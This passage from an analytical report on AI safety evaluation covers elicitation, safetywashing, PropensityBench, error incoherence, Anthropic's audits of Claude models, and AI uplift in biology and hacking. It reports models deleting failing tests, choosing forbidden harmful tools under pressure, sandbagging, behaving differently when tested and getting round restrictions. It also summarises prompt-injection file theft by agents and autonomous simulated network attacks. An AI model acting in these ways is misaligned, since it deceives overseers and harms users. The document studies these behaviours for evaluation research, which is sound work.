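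### Developers catch the clumsy version and correct it

Suppose a weak coding model deletes failing tests in 100 cases during training and mentions it in its summary in 95 of them. The developers notice those 95 and train the model until it stops. A stronger model deletes tests just as often, but its work is harder to follow, so the developers notice and correct only 60 cases. Both released models will pass any test built from the cases the developers knew about.

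The weak model may really be better behaved after this correction. But the training method worked mainly because the misbehaviour was easy to see, so we can't conclude that the method produces well-behaved models in general. A developer that relied on it for the stronger model would miss 40 cases instead of 5.

A developer can expose this by publishing what earlier versions did, how it found each problem and what it changed. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-4 when it printed an early version's answers next to the released model's. Testing the released model in situations not used in the correction also helps, because it shows whether the fix extends beyond the known cases. Outsiders can't easily judge how often clumsiness helps in this way, since most of the evidence is in the developers' own training records.

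### The test withholds the access that matters

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a system tested under restricted access may pose different risks when people connect it to more powerful tools or offer it to different users. In *RedTeamCUA*, the risk of file theft depended heavily on the tool. The agents never managed to steal files by posting them on a forum or uploading them to a shared drive, so testing only on the forum would have suggested that the files were safe. But on a copy of a workplace chat program, where the agents only had to send a message, GPT-4o succeeded in 30% of the tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33%.

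Whether attacks succeed also depends on supervision. Operator asks for the user's permission before critical actions and stops for confirmation when it detects a planted instruction. Attacks succeeded in 8% of the main tests with an attentive user and in 31% when the simulated user approved everything. The 8% rate therefore applies to Operator when a careful user supervises it, and some customers will be less careful.

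Testers should therefore use the tools and the level of supervision that customers will use, repeat the test with more generous access, and report the level of access next to each score.

### The tester does not find the ability

*Elicitation* means drawing out what a model can do. It includes writing better prompts, connecting tools, allowing more time and sometimes training the model further for the task. If testers elicit badly, a capable model looks weak, and its developer may wrongly make an inability argument for it. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says testers should put as much effort into elicitation as the relevant attackers could.

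METR (2024), which grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, measured how much agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gained from OpenAI's later training and from modest extra elicitation. Its example testing protocol adds a safety margin because the developer, or an outsider who steals the model, may improve it after the test.

More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave leading models much larger budgets than usual of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It tested them on tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and other fields, and found that tests with a fixed budget can systematically understate what agents can do. According to The Decoder, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens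 than older ones did, so a budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's. On a set of medical questions, however, every model reached its best score within the standard budget.

A single failure can reveal little about a model's abilities. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network that includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so the test showed little about its skill with the industrial systems. On AISI's simulated attacks generally, the model's performance was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

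A tester can raise the budget until the score stops rising, improve the prompts and tools, and let the model start a long task at a later stage. Even then, a low score leaves some doubt about whether the model lacks the capability being tested. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

### The score follows general ability

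Some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to examine this across many benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put all the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varied most between models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used it as a score for general capability.

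Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. The tests of ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability is hard to tell apart from another test of ability. They counted correlations below 40% as low.

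| Benchmark | What earns a good safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get round refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ethical violations in text games | −53.0% |
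| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models tended to score higher on around half of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and present this as progress on safety, which is what the title means by "safetywashing".

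A weak model can pass for a safe one on WMDP, which gives its best safety scores to the models that know least about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. Ren and colleagues rightly consider the benchmark resistant to safetywashing, because making a model more capable lowers its score. For the same reason, the weakest model will usually score best, regardless of what it would do with the knowledge if it had it. WMDP is useful as a measure of dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't measure alignment.

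The way a benchmark is scored can matter as much as its questions. Ren and colleagues examined calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards a model for being right. Another measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20.1%.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues found the same kind of contrast with R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Scores that gave equal credit for recognising unsafe and harmless records had a 71% correlation with scores on a general knowledge test, but for the harmless records alone the correlation was 16%. The correlation for harmless records had been 85% when they tested only nine models, and it fell as they added more. The correlations in *Safetywashing* also come from one group of models, mostly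 from 2023 and 2024, and could be quite different for today's models.

Wang and colleagues found no consistent link between general knowledge and safety across their tests. Models with similar knowledge differed in safety from one developer to another, so capability alone does not determine safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and classed 24 as measuring safety only, which leaves readers unable to check whether a safe score reflects good behaviour or inability. Reporting a measure of ability next to the safety score, and comparing models of similar ability, would help readers tell the two apart.

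### Confusion can look like misalignment

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and read weakness as bad intent, because a weak model can do harm without aiming to. TruthfulQA is often used in experiments on deception, but a model can fail it through ignorance. Ren and colleagues quote a distinction between truthful statements, which match the world, and honest ones, which match what the model itself "believes". A model that repeats a popular myth it absorbed from its training data is untruthful but not dishonest.

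Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out temporary files, and it deletes a folder of finished work. The tester can label the folders clearly and run the task again. If the deletions stop, the agent was probably confused. If they continue, or if most of the deleted files record the agent's own mistakes, confusion is a poor explanation. The user loses the work either way, but greater ability would probably fix the confusion, whereas it would make a misaligned agent more dangerous.

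### Measuring willingness and ability separately

A better design measures attempts, willingness and ability separately and doesn't combine them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, explains why no single number is enough to assess misuse risk. Measuring only a model's knowledge overstates the risk if the model refuses to share it. Its refusal rate can understate the risk, because the few answers it does give may be usable. A score for how harmful its answers are covers only the requests it answered.

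Simulated tools can measure whether a model is willing to do something harmful, such as break into a computer, even if it lacks the skill to do it unaided. Each task in *PropensityBench* gives the model a safe tool and a harmful one, with instructions that say both will do the job but warn about the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning errors that are not the model's fault, while the task adds pressure, such as a deadline. Because the tools are simulated, choosing the harmful one has no real consequences.

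A model that refuses a dangerous task scores zero on it however skilled it is, so measuring its ability requires a different test. The developer can train a copy of the model to comply with every request and test that copy in a secure environment. The copy's score shows roughly what the model could do if its refusals failed.

To see what these measurements add, suppose that four models each carry out 200 ordinary tasks in which they could do serious harm, but none does. The figures are invented.

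| Model | Harms in 200 tasks | Attempts in those tasks | Picked the harmful tool in simulation | Could say which tool was harmful | Success rate of the copy trained to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 80 | 40% | 95% | Under 1% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0% | 98% | 60% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 40% | 90% | Under 1% |
| F | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | Under 1% |

Judged by outcomes alone, the four models are equally safe. But Model C kept trying to do harm and failing, which shows only when attempts are counted. Model E looks as good as Model D until the simulation spells out its options, which suggests that it never noticed its opportunities in the ordinary tasks. Model F picked the harmful tool half the time, more than any other model, but it could not say which tool was harmful and was probably choosing at random. Its result is evidence of confusion and only weak evidence of willingness to do harm. Only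 Model D could have done serious harm, so its clean record is the only one that is evidence of alignment.

Suppose the developer gives C the same ability as D without changing C's willingness. C would then attempt harm in 40% of tasks and succeed in 60% of those attempts, causing 48 harms in 200 tasks. E would do the same once it could recognise its opportunities. Willingness may change as models improve, but the table at least shows which models to worry about.

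The test doesn't show that Model D is safe either. If it attempted harm in 1.5% of tasks, it would still complete 200 tasks without an attempt about one time in 20. With a 60% chance that each attempt succeeds, it would cause about 9,000 harms in a million tasks. A capable model therefore needs a much longer test than a weak one before anyone can rely on its good behaviour.

Even a long test of this kind assumes that the model behaves in it as it would elsewhere. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports two reasons Anthropic gives for doubting this in its 2026 *Risk Report*. A model may underperform on purpose, in which case a low score does not show that it lacks the ability. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use, which would make both its attempts and its choices with simulated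 tools unreliable evidence. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic and intends to keep monitoring models in real use, so that its case for their safety doesn't rest on tests alone.

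## Do models misbehave more or less as they become more capable?

No known simple rule predicts how often a model misbehaves from how capable it is, which makes harm harder to forecast. In early experiments, larger models did worse than small ones on some tasks. This suggested a worrying pattern in which misbehavior increases with capability, but later models did not follow this pattern.

### When bigger models did worse

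TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, consists of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, while people managed 94%. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models trained to predict human writing are better at reproducing what people write, which includes many myths.

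Part of the small models' advantage on TruthfulQA came from giving more answers that contained no information, which the test counted as truthful because they asserted nothing false. The test also measures only how often a model says something false. A harmless superstition counts as much as dangerous medical advice, so the results do not show whether larger models' falsehoods were more serious.

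The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues described the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One of them, called hindsight neglect, asked whether a person had been right to take a bet. In the worked examples before the question, every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The question itself then broke this pattern, for example by describing a bad bet that had won. Larger models tended to judge the bet by its result instead of its odds. In another task, models had to finish a well-known saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the famous ending. Both tasks measure how often models make a particular mistake, and neither mistake is harmful in itself.

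Much of this pattern disappeared in later models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the same 11 tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four tasks. On six others, it fell at first and then recovered in the largest models. GPT-4 also reversed the trend on the hindsight neglect task.

In 2021, larger models tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, but this relation reversed within about three years because developers started training models to answer questions accurately instead of just continuing text. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the benchmark before its final training and much better afterwards. By 2024, among the chat models in *Safetywashing*, more capable models clearly scored higher. A forecast based on the 2021 trend would have underestimated GPT-4's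 score.

### Choosing a forbidden tool under pressure

The tasks above mostly measure mistakes, whereas *PropensityBench*, released in November 2025, measures how often a model knowingly does something it has been told not to do. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the model a safe tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or gathering resources for itself.

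Each run of a scenario applies one of six kinds of pressure. The model may face a deadline, financial losses, a shortage of resources or a threat to its own future. It may also be offered more power, or told that nobody is checking its work closely. The pressure builds over 12 messages. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders change from automated systems to senior executives. The run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or has gone through all 12 messages. The model's score is the percentage of runs in which it used the harmful tool, averaged over the four fields.

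| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, harmful tool given a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
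| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |

On average, the models said in more than 99% of scenarios, when asked separately, that the harmful tool was off limits, yet they used it in 46.9% of runs, so ignorance does not explain these scores.

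The paper measured capability using ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The correlation between a model's rating and its safety, defined as 100 minus its misbehaviour score under full pressure, was about 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of this size accounts for about 1% of the differences in safety between models.

The paper concludes that capability and propensity are largely decoupled, but 12 models are too few to establish this. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. LMArena votes are also an imperfect measure of capability, since people vote for answers they like. The safest conclusion is that any link is too weak or too irregular to predict one model's behaviour from its rating. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were both leading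 models in 2025, but one chose the harmful tool more than seven times as often as the other.

The table suggests that developers' choices matter more than capability. OpenAI's o3 misbehaved less than weaker related models, and the larger Llama misbehaved less than the smaller one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro misbehaved slightly more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash under full pressure, and ten times as often with no pressure. The wording of the test also had a large effect. When the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's misbehavior rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the instructions still warned the model about that tool by name.

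*PropensityBench* measures how often models misbehave, but not how severe the misbehaviour is. Every use of a harmful tool counts the same, whether it would have exposed a log file or helped to make a weapon. Because the tools are simulated, the scores also don't reflect how a model's capability affects the harm it would cause.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) contains a smaller comparison that points the same way. Its four openly available models performed similarly on hacking challenges, each solving between 7 and 11 out of 40. On a test with 1,000 scenarios that put models under pressure to contradict what they know, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed honest 87% of the time, while the other three scored between 45% and 50% when judged on their final answers. Meta then raised its own model's honesty from 45% to 57% just by giving it better instructions about how to reason.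 Meta also writes that unsafe propensities "tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale", but its comparison cannot test this because it does not vary scale.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Even if capability does not set the rate of failures, it might change what kind of failures they are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by steadily doing the same wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They ran each model on the same task at least 30 times in most experiments and split its error into two parts:

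error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how widely individual results scatter around that average. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance, from 0 (every error is consistent) to 1 (every error is inconsistent).

Suppose two coding models each write the same program many times, and two automatic checks score each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first model always passes one check and always fails the other. The second passes each check half the time. Both models fail half of their checks, so their average squared error is 0.5. The first model's error is all bias, so its incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 0. The second model's average score on each check is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the target, so its squared bias is 0.25. The other 0.25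 of its error is variance, so its incoherence is 0.5. Running the job again often helps the second model but never the first.

Hägele and colleagues measured the incoherence of errors made by Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming jobs and questions about AI risk. In all of these, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning is partly a sign of a harder task, so they also compared runs on the same task. The longer runs were clearly more incoherent than the shorter ones, although they succeeded about as often.

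Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model behaves less erratically overall. For example, if a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4, and a large one has 0.05 and 0.15, incoherence rises from 50% to 75% while variance falls by more than half.

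Hägele and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

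That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. A consistent error in an exam usually means that the model has learned something false, not that its goals differ from its developer's, so a drop in bias on chemistry questions is little evidence about goals. Conversely, high variance can hide a consistent goal, because a model can pursue one goal in many ways. Part of the study measured how much the text of answers to open-ended questions about AI risk varied. A model that consistently tried to avoid being shut down would score as highly variable if it made a different argument each time.

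Under this measure, rare misbehaviour also counts as incoherent almost by definition. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work in 1 run out of 100 and behaves perfectly in the rest. Counting sabotage as 1 and good behaviour as 0, its average error is 0.01, its squared bias is 0.0001, and its incoherence is 99%. The score would be the same even if the model carefully planned each act of sabotage. Serious misbehaviour in current models is rare, so a high incoherence score does not rule out such planning.

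Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had accurate targets, whereas developers often train models on scores that only approximate what they want. As models become more capable, both random error and failure to learn the training goal may shrink towards zero. The remaining errors would come from the gap between the training goal and the intended one, and they would be consistent. The researchers therefore think their results make research on reward hacking more important.

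The study gives a good reason to expect accidents from capable models on long jobs. Averaging several answers reduced variance in the experiments, but an agent cannot average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a database. The study does not show how bad such accidents would be, because its error measure records how far a result is from the target, not how much damage it does.

### One developer's models over time

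Models from different companies differ in training as well as capability, so comparing them confuses the two. Following one company's models reduces that problem, and Anthropic publishes enough to make it possible. Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs an audit in which an investigator model puts the new model into simulated situations. A judge model scores the new model's conduct from 1 to 10 on several dozen kinds of behaviour. For misbehaviour, 1 is the best score.

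The trend is uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 was broadly more capable than its predecessor, and Anthropic found a comparably low rate of misaligned behaviour in both. Claude Mythos Preview's benchmark scores were then what Anthropic called a "striking leap" over those of Opus 4.6. The model also improved on essentially all the safety measures, according to *Overview*, part of an outside summary of its system card. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour.

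Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes it as the most capable model the company had trained, but slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. It was roughly level with Opus 4.8 on alignment and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 then scored better than Mythos 5 and became the company's most aligned model on the audit. The company also reported that Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5.

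The overall comparisons also hide that some behaviors worsened while others improved. Mythos 5 was somewhat more reckless with tools than Mythos Preview and more inclined to report suspected wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. But when it had seen information it was told not to use, it admitted this unprompted much more often than earlier models did.

Some of the decline had little to do with capability. In a test with 61 malicious requests to a coding agent, each run ten times, Mythos 5 refused 90% and Mythos Preview refused 95%. On 61 legitimate requests about similar subjects, Mythos 5 helped in 99.6% of cases and Mythos Preview in 91%. Mythos 5 was more willing to help with both kinds of request, and a developer can adjust that willingness in training. Anthropic had Mythos Preview review the assessment, and that review says the company expected some of the declines because of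 decisions meant to improve the model in other ways.

Refusal tests like this one measure a rate. The audit scores are harder to interpret because, according to the system card, a lower score means a lower "rate or severity" of the behaviour. An average of 1.4 could mean that 40% of sessions scored 2 for something trivial and the rest scored 1. It could also mean that about 4% scored 10 for something appalling and the rest scored 1, which would be much more worrying.

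Scores from different system cards are also hard to compare, because Anthropic keeps changing the audit. The audit for Mythos Preview used about 2,300 sessions. The audit for Mythos 5 used about 2,900 and added 86 situations that began with real work sessions and offered good opportunities to undermine Anthropic. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since their absolute level depends on the choice of situations. A difference between Mythos Preview's 1.4 and a score from a later card is therefore not enough to show a trend. Rankings within a card are more reliable, because every model in the comparison goes through the same audit.

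Anthropic also evaluated its models itself, largely using its own models. In the Mythos 5 audit, the investigators were Mythos 5 and a version of Opus 4.8 with less safety training. The judge was Mythos Preview, which scored itself slightly better than Mythos 5. The two investigators generally agreed about which models were better, but a bias in the judge would have affected both sets of results. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi relays forecaster Peter Wildeford's similar complaint that Claude models were doing too much of the evaluation of Claude, and calls for independent evaluators with real authority.

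Outside testing by AISI also confirmed one of Mythos 5's weaknesses. When testers wrote the beginning of some misconduct and attributed it to the model, Mythos 5 was more likely than other recent Claude models to continue it. This supports one finding but not the whole ranking.

### Fewer incidents, more damage

Capability alone is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves. Misbehaviour rates can differ several-fold between similarly capable models from different developers. Among recent Claude models, one more capable release behaved better and another behaved slightly worse. Greater capability can plausibly lower the rate, because a stronger model understands its instructions better and makes fewer careless mistakes, but it can also raise the rate, because the model finds more shortcuts that its developer failed to rule out. The net effect seems to depend heavily on training and on the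 situation, so a forecaster has to estimate the rate separately for each model.

Capability has a more predictable effect on how much damage each incident can do. Suppose that an older model misbehaves in 1,000 out of a million tasks, each time leaving a mess that an engineer can clean up in ten minutes. A newer model misbehaves in only 100 tasks out of a million. But people trust it with whole projects, and each incident takes 20 hours to repair. The rate has fallen to a tenth of what it was, while the repair work has grown from about 167 hours to 2,000. (These figures are invented.)

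The answer also depends on whether misbehaviour is counted per action or per task. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 1 action out of 10,000 and takes 100 actions per task, so it misbehaves in about 1% of its tasks. If a newer model misbehaves in only 1 action out of 50,000 but takes 2,000 actions per task, it misbehaves in about 4%. A developer could truthfully report that misbehaviour per action had fallen by 80%, even though a customer who assigns whole tasks would see it four times as often.

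Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5 and found that the model got around a restriction to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, about as often as Mythos Preview had. This rate doesn't measure how serious the breaches were, which depends on what each restriction was protecting.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk is rising. The audit scores cannot settle whether he is right, because they do not track the size of the harm that each model could cause. They do show that his view is consistent with better behaviour. *Section 4a*, from the outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, quotes Anthropic describing that model as its best-aligned so far and also as probably its greatest alignment-related risk.

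## How much harm does a given capability lead to?

Misuse is the best place to test the common assumption in forecasts of AI harm that harm rises in proportion to capability. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful goal, so the model's own goals matter least. Most of the evidence comes from biology and hacking, and the two fields look quite different. In biology, models with expert-level test scores have added little to what beginners can do in a laboratory. In hacking, models now carry out whole simulated attacks by themselves, and the harm depends largely on who can use them and how fast defenders repair their systems.

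### From a test score to damage

A high score on a benchmark leads to harm only if several other things happen. The skill must let someone do more in practice than they could with the tools they already had. Someone who wants to do harm and has access to the model must then make an attempt. The attempt must get past the defences and cause damage that the victims cannot quickly undo. A forecast of harm can be wrong about any of these steps.

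| Link | What a forecaster may assume | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Score to uplift | A model that answers like an expert makes its user perform like one | The user asks the wrong questions, misses errors in the answers or lacks manual skill |
| Uplift to attempt | People who could do harm will try | Few want to, or those who want to cannot get the model |
| Attempt to success | Defences stay as they are | Defenders repair the weakness first, or attackers become too fast for them |
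| Success to damage | Every success does about the same harm | One break-in exposes hundreds of companies, or a backup undoes it in a day |

Forecasting the harm means multiplying the estimates for all four links, so small errors can produce a very large one. A forecaster whose estimate is double the true value at every link overstates the harm by a factor of 16, and one whose estimate is half the true value at every link understates it by a factor of 16. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 256.

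*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that assessing whether AI raises biological risk requires both a sound account of how it could do so and a robust way to test that account. It found the research at the time immature and often speculative. Researchers have since published a large forecasting study and a large laboratory trial.

### What experts expected in biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 imagined advances in AI, and for some of these with safeguards in place.

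For one of the advances, participants had to suppose that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in virology experiments. For another, they had to suppose that AI let half of non-experts make live influenza virus. In the influenza case, the researchers also asked about two safeguards together. Under the first, developers would keep the weights of leading models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

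| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| A model matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% |

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% means one such epidemic about every 67 years on average, instead of about every 330. Each would kill at least 100,000 people, so the rise adds an average of at least 1,200 deaths a year. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

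Most participants thought no model would match the best virology team until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Most of the experts had therefore been wrong by at least five years about a capability they considered dangerous.

The current risk may differ from the participants' estimate of 1.5%. They had to imagine a model reaching that test score by early 2026, which most of them thought very unlikely. They may have pictured a world in which AI was advancing quickly in every respect, so their estimate may reflect more than the effect of the score.

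The experts' estimates also seem inconsistent with each other. They gave a slightly higher risk for a model scoring well on a virology test than for half of non-experts actually being able to make a virus, even though the score is worrying mainly because the model might help people make one. The difference is small, and people find it hard to be consistent about such rare events. But it suggests that the experts had no settled view of how much a model with a good score adds to what people can do.

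Ten years without such an epidemic wouldn't settle the matter either, because that would happen with a probability of about 97% if the annual risk were 0.3% and about 86% if it were 1.5%.

### What novices did in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested the link between score and uplift. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups: 77 people had access to language models and the internet, and 76 had access to only the internet.

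On the trial's main measure, four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models included o3, which had matched the best virologists on a written test but gave beginners no detectable help in finishing the work. The developers' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so they cannot explain the result.

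The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

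Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks in a statistical analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Still, both analyses make a very large effect unlikely.

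The gap between the test and the trial probably has several causes. Unlike experts, beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. Some of the work is manual, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Four in ten participants with models never gave them a picture of their work. AISI finds that leading models far outperform people with doctorates on written biology questions, but warns that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a trained researcher can give.

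The trial could overstate the danger, because participants had a stocked laboratory and separate, partly simplified tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the materials and equipment and do the whole job. It could also understate the danger, because trained biologists might get more out of a model than beginners do, and the models date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

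The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak after seeing the trial's results. They also predicted that such an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. So they thought much of any gain in laboratory skill would be lost in the later steps needed to cause an outbreak.

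### Simulated attacks on computer networks

In hacking, fewer obstacles separate a high score from a working attack, because a model with access to a computer can run the commands itself. Its user needs no manual skill and little understanding.

AISI tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. An attack on one of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

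A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed Cooling Tower, the simulated attack that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10.

A small gain in skill can double the number of attacks a model completes. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would finish the attack only about 3% of the time. It would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 30% of the time, and about 98% to finish 60% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest why a long attack can remain out of reach through years of improvement and then become feasible within months.

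The Last Ones had no defenders, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI's later test, Zero Energy, was much harder because the simulated network had stronger security and the designers had not planted a route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

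Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company. It had automatic protection but no security staff to respond, some standard protections were off, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also disabled. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

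Results depend heavily on what testers mean by a hardened target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. A forecaster who had only one of these two evaluations could be quite wrong about what GPT-6 Astra can break into.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

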